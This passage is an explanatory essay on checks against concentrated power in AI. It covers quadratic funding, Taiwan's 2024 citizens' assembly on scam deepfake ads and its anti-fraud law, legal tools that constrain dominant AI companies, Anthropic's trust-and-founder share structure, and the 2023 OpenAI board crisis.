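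Another is quadratic funding, which Buterin and Weyl invented with Zoë Hitzig to divide public money among projects. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so many small donors count for more than one donor who gives the same total. If 100 people give 1 euro each, the project gets 100², or 10,000 euros, while a single gift of 100 euros brings in only 100.

The method fails if donors collude. Two people who each give *x* to a project they share receive (2√*x*)², or 4*x*, a profit of 2*x* however large *x* is. Buterin has proposed limiting how much public money any pair of donors can attract. Whoever sets that limit, or writes the scoring rule for Polis, has some power over the result, although both rules can be public.

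### Taiwan's assembly

Tang, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, describes how Taiwan used such methods against deepfake advertisements, in which fake videos of famous people promote investment scams. The assembly met online on 23 March 2024, and its official subject was broader: how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* sets out the procedure:

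1. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies.
2. They selected people to match the population by age, sex and region, and 447 attended.
3. Participants joined 44 online groups of about ten. Software timed the speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk.
4. The groups discussed arguments for and against each proposal, then put questions to experts.
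5. Participants answered a survey before and after the discussions.

Afterwards, 85.5% supported heavy fines for platforms that harmed the integrity of information by misusing AI, slightly fewer than before. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%, so the discussions seem to have changed some minds.

Tang says a final package won over 85% support, but the ministry's record lists results only for separate statements. Those results warrant some caution, because 85% agreed that platforms should have the main responsibility and 86% agreed that the government should. Fewer than 1% of the people invited had replied, and about 88% of participants had a college education.

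In July 2024, Taiwan passed a law against online fraud. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that large platforms must check who their advertisers are and remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice. If they don't, they may have to compensate victims. The government can also fine the platforms up to 10 million Taiwan dollars (about $345,000) and, in serious cases, restrict their internet traffic. In May 2025 it fined Meta 1 million Taiwan dollars over two advertisements. At that rate, fines for 1,000 advertisements would total about $17 million.

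The assembly's influence on the law is unclear. The ministry says only that the findings matched the cabinet's draft, and Tang described an earlier law that made platforms pay for some scams, apparently before the assembly met. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that losses from online scams fell by half in the first year of Taiwan's wider campaign against fraud. But the scams have continued. Meta says it removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*.

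The assembly could not give orders to companies. Its support probably made it easier for the government to act, but the government's power over the platforms came from the fines and the threat to restrict traffic. The platforms also earn money from Taiwanese advertising, whereas an AI developer with few customers in Taiwan could leave.

### Which decisions can the law take away?

Several kinds of law can limit a dominant AI company, each by removing a different decision from the company's control. Jurisdictions with larger markets have more leverage over such a company.

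| Legal tool | Decision the company loses | Decisions it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Whether to buy rivals or shut them out | What to build, and usually what to charge |
| Interoperability and data portability | Whether customers can take their records to a rival | How its own model works |
| Public computing power | Which outsiders can afford to train and test models | Everything about its own models |
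| Liability | Whether victims pay for the harm it causes | How to prevent that harm |
| The European Commission's powers | Whether a model that breaks EU rules stays on sale there | What it does outside the EU |

Competition law can be slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A year later, the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine and its AI assistant, but did not require it to sell its Chrome browser. Competition law also does little about a company that dominates because its product is better.

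Data portability can work faster because it does not require proof of wrongdoing. If moving to an equally good assistant would cost a customer $300 in lost records and repeated work, the current supplier can charge almost $300 more than its rival. Portability that cuts the cost of moving to $20 would limit that premium to about $20. Tang cites a Utah law, in force since July 2026, that lets people take their social-media connections to another service. Unlike mandated diffusion, portability does not make a company share its technology.

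Public computing power, such as Konwinski's research commons, would let scientists check companies' claims without asking the companies for access. But a public centre with 17,000 advanced chips would have only about 1% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The government would also decide who could use the centre, unless independent panels did.

Liability makes companies take account of harm to other people. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to remove a 1% risk of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a developer that would have to pay for any damage will spend the $2 million. But liability deters much less when the possible damage is greater than everything the company owns.

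The European Commission can act before anyone suffers harm. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). This gives one public body a lot of power, but companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The law also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has much less say over what developers do with unreleased models.

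### Divided control inside Anthropic

A company can also divide authority over its own decisions, including those about unreleased models. Anthropic described such a structure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, October 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

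The founders therefore cannot choose most of the directors, and the trust cannot outvote them on other shareholder matters. Public shareholders can neither choose most of the directors nor outvote the founders, even if they own nearly all of the company. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their votes. The founders lose control of those other votes only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share.

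This divides power, but only among people close to Anthropic. The company's users and the wider public have no vote. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so it is only as secure as the rules for amending it. The trustees and directors also need accurate information from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

A board can have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had no formal vote, but OpenAI could not run without them. If AI takes over most of the research at such companies, their staff will lose this power, which they could use to stop a chief executive as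 well as to protect one.
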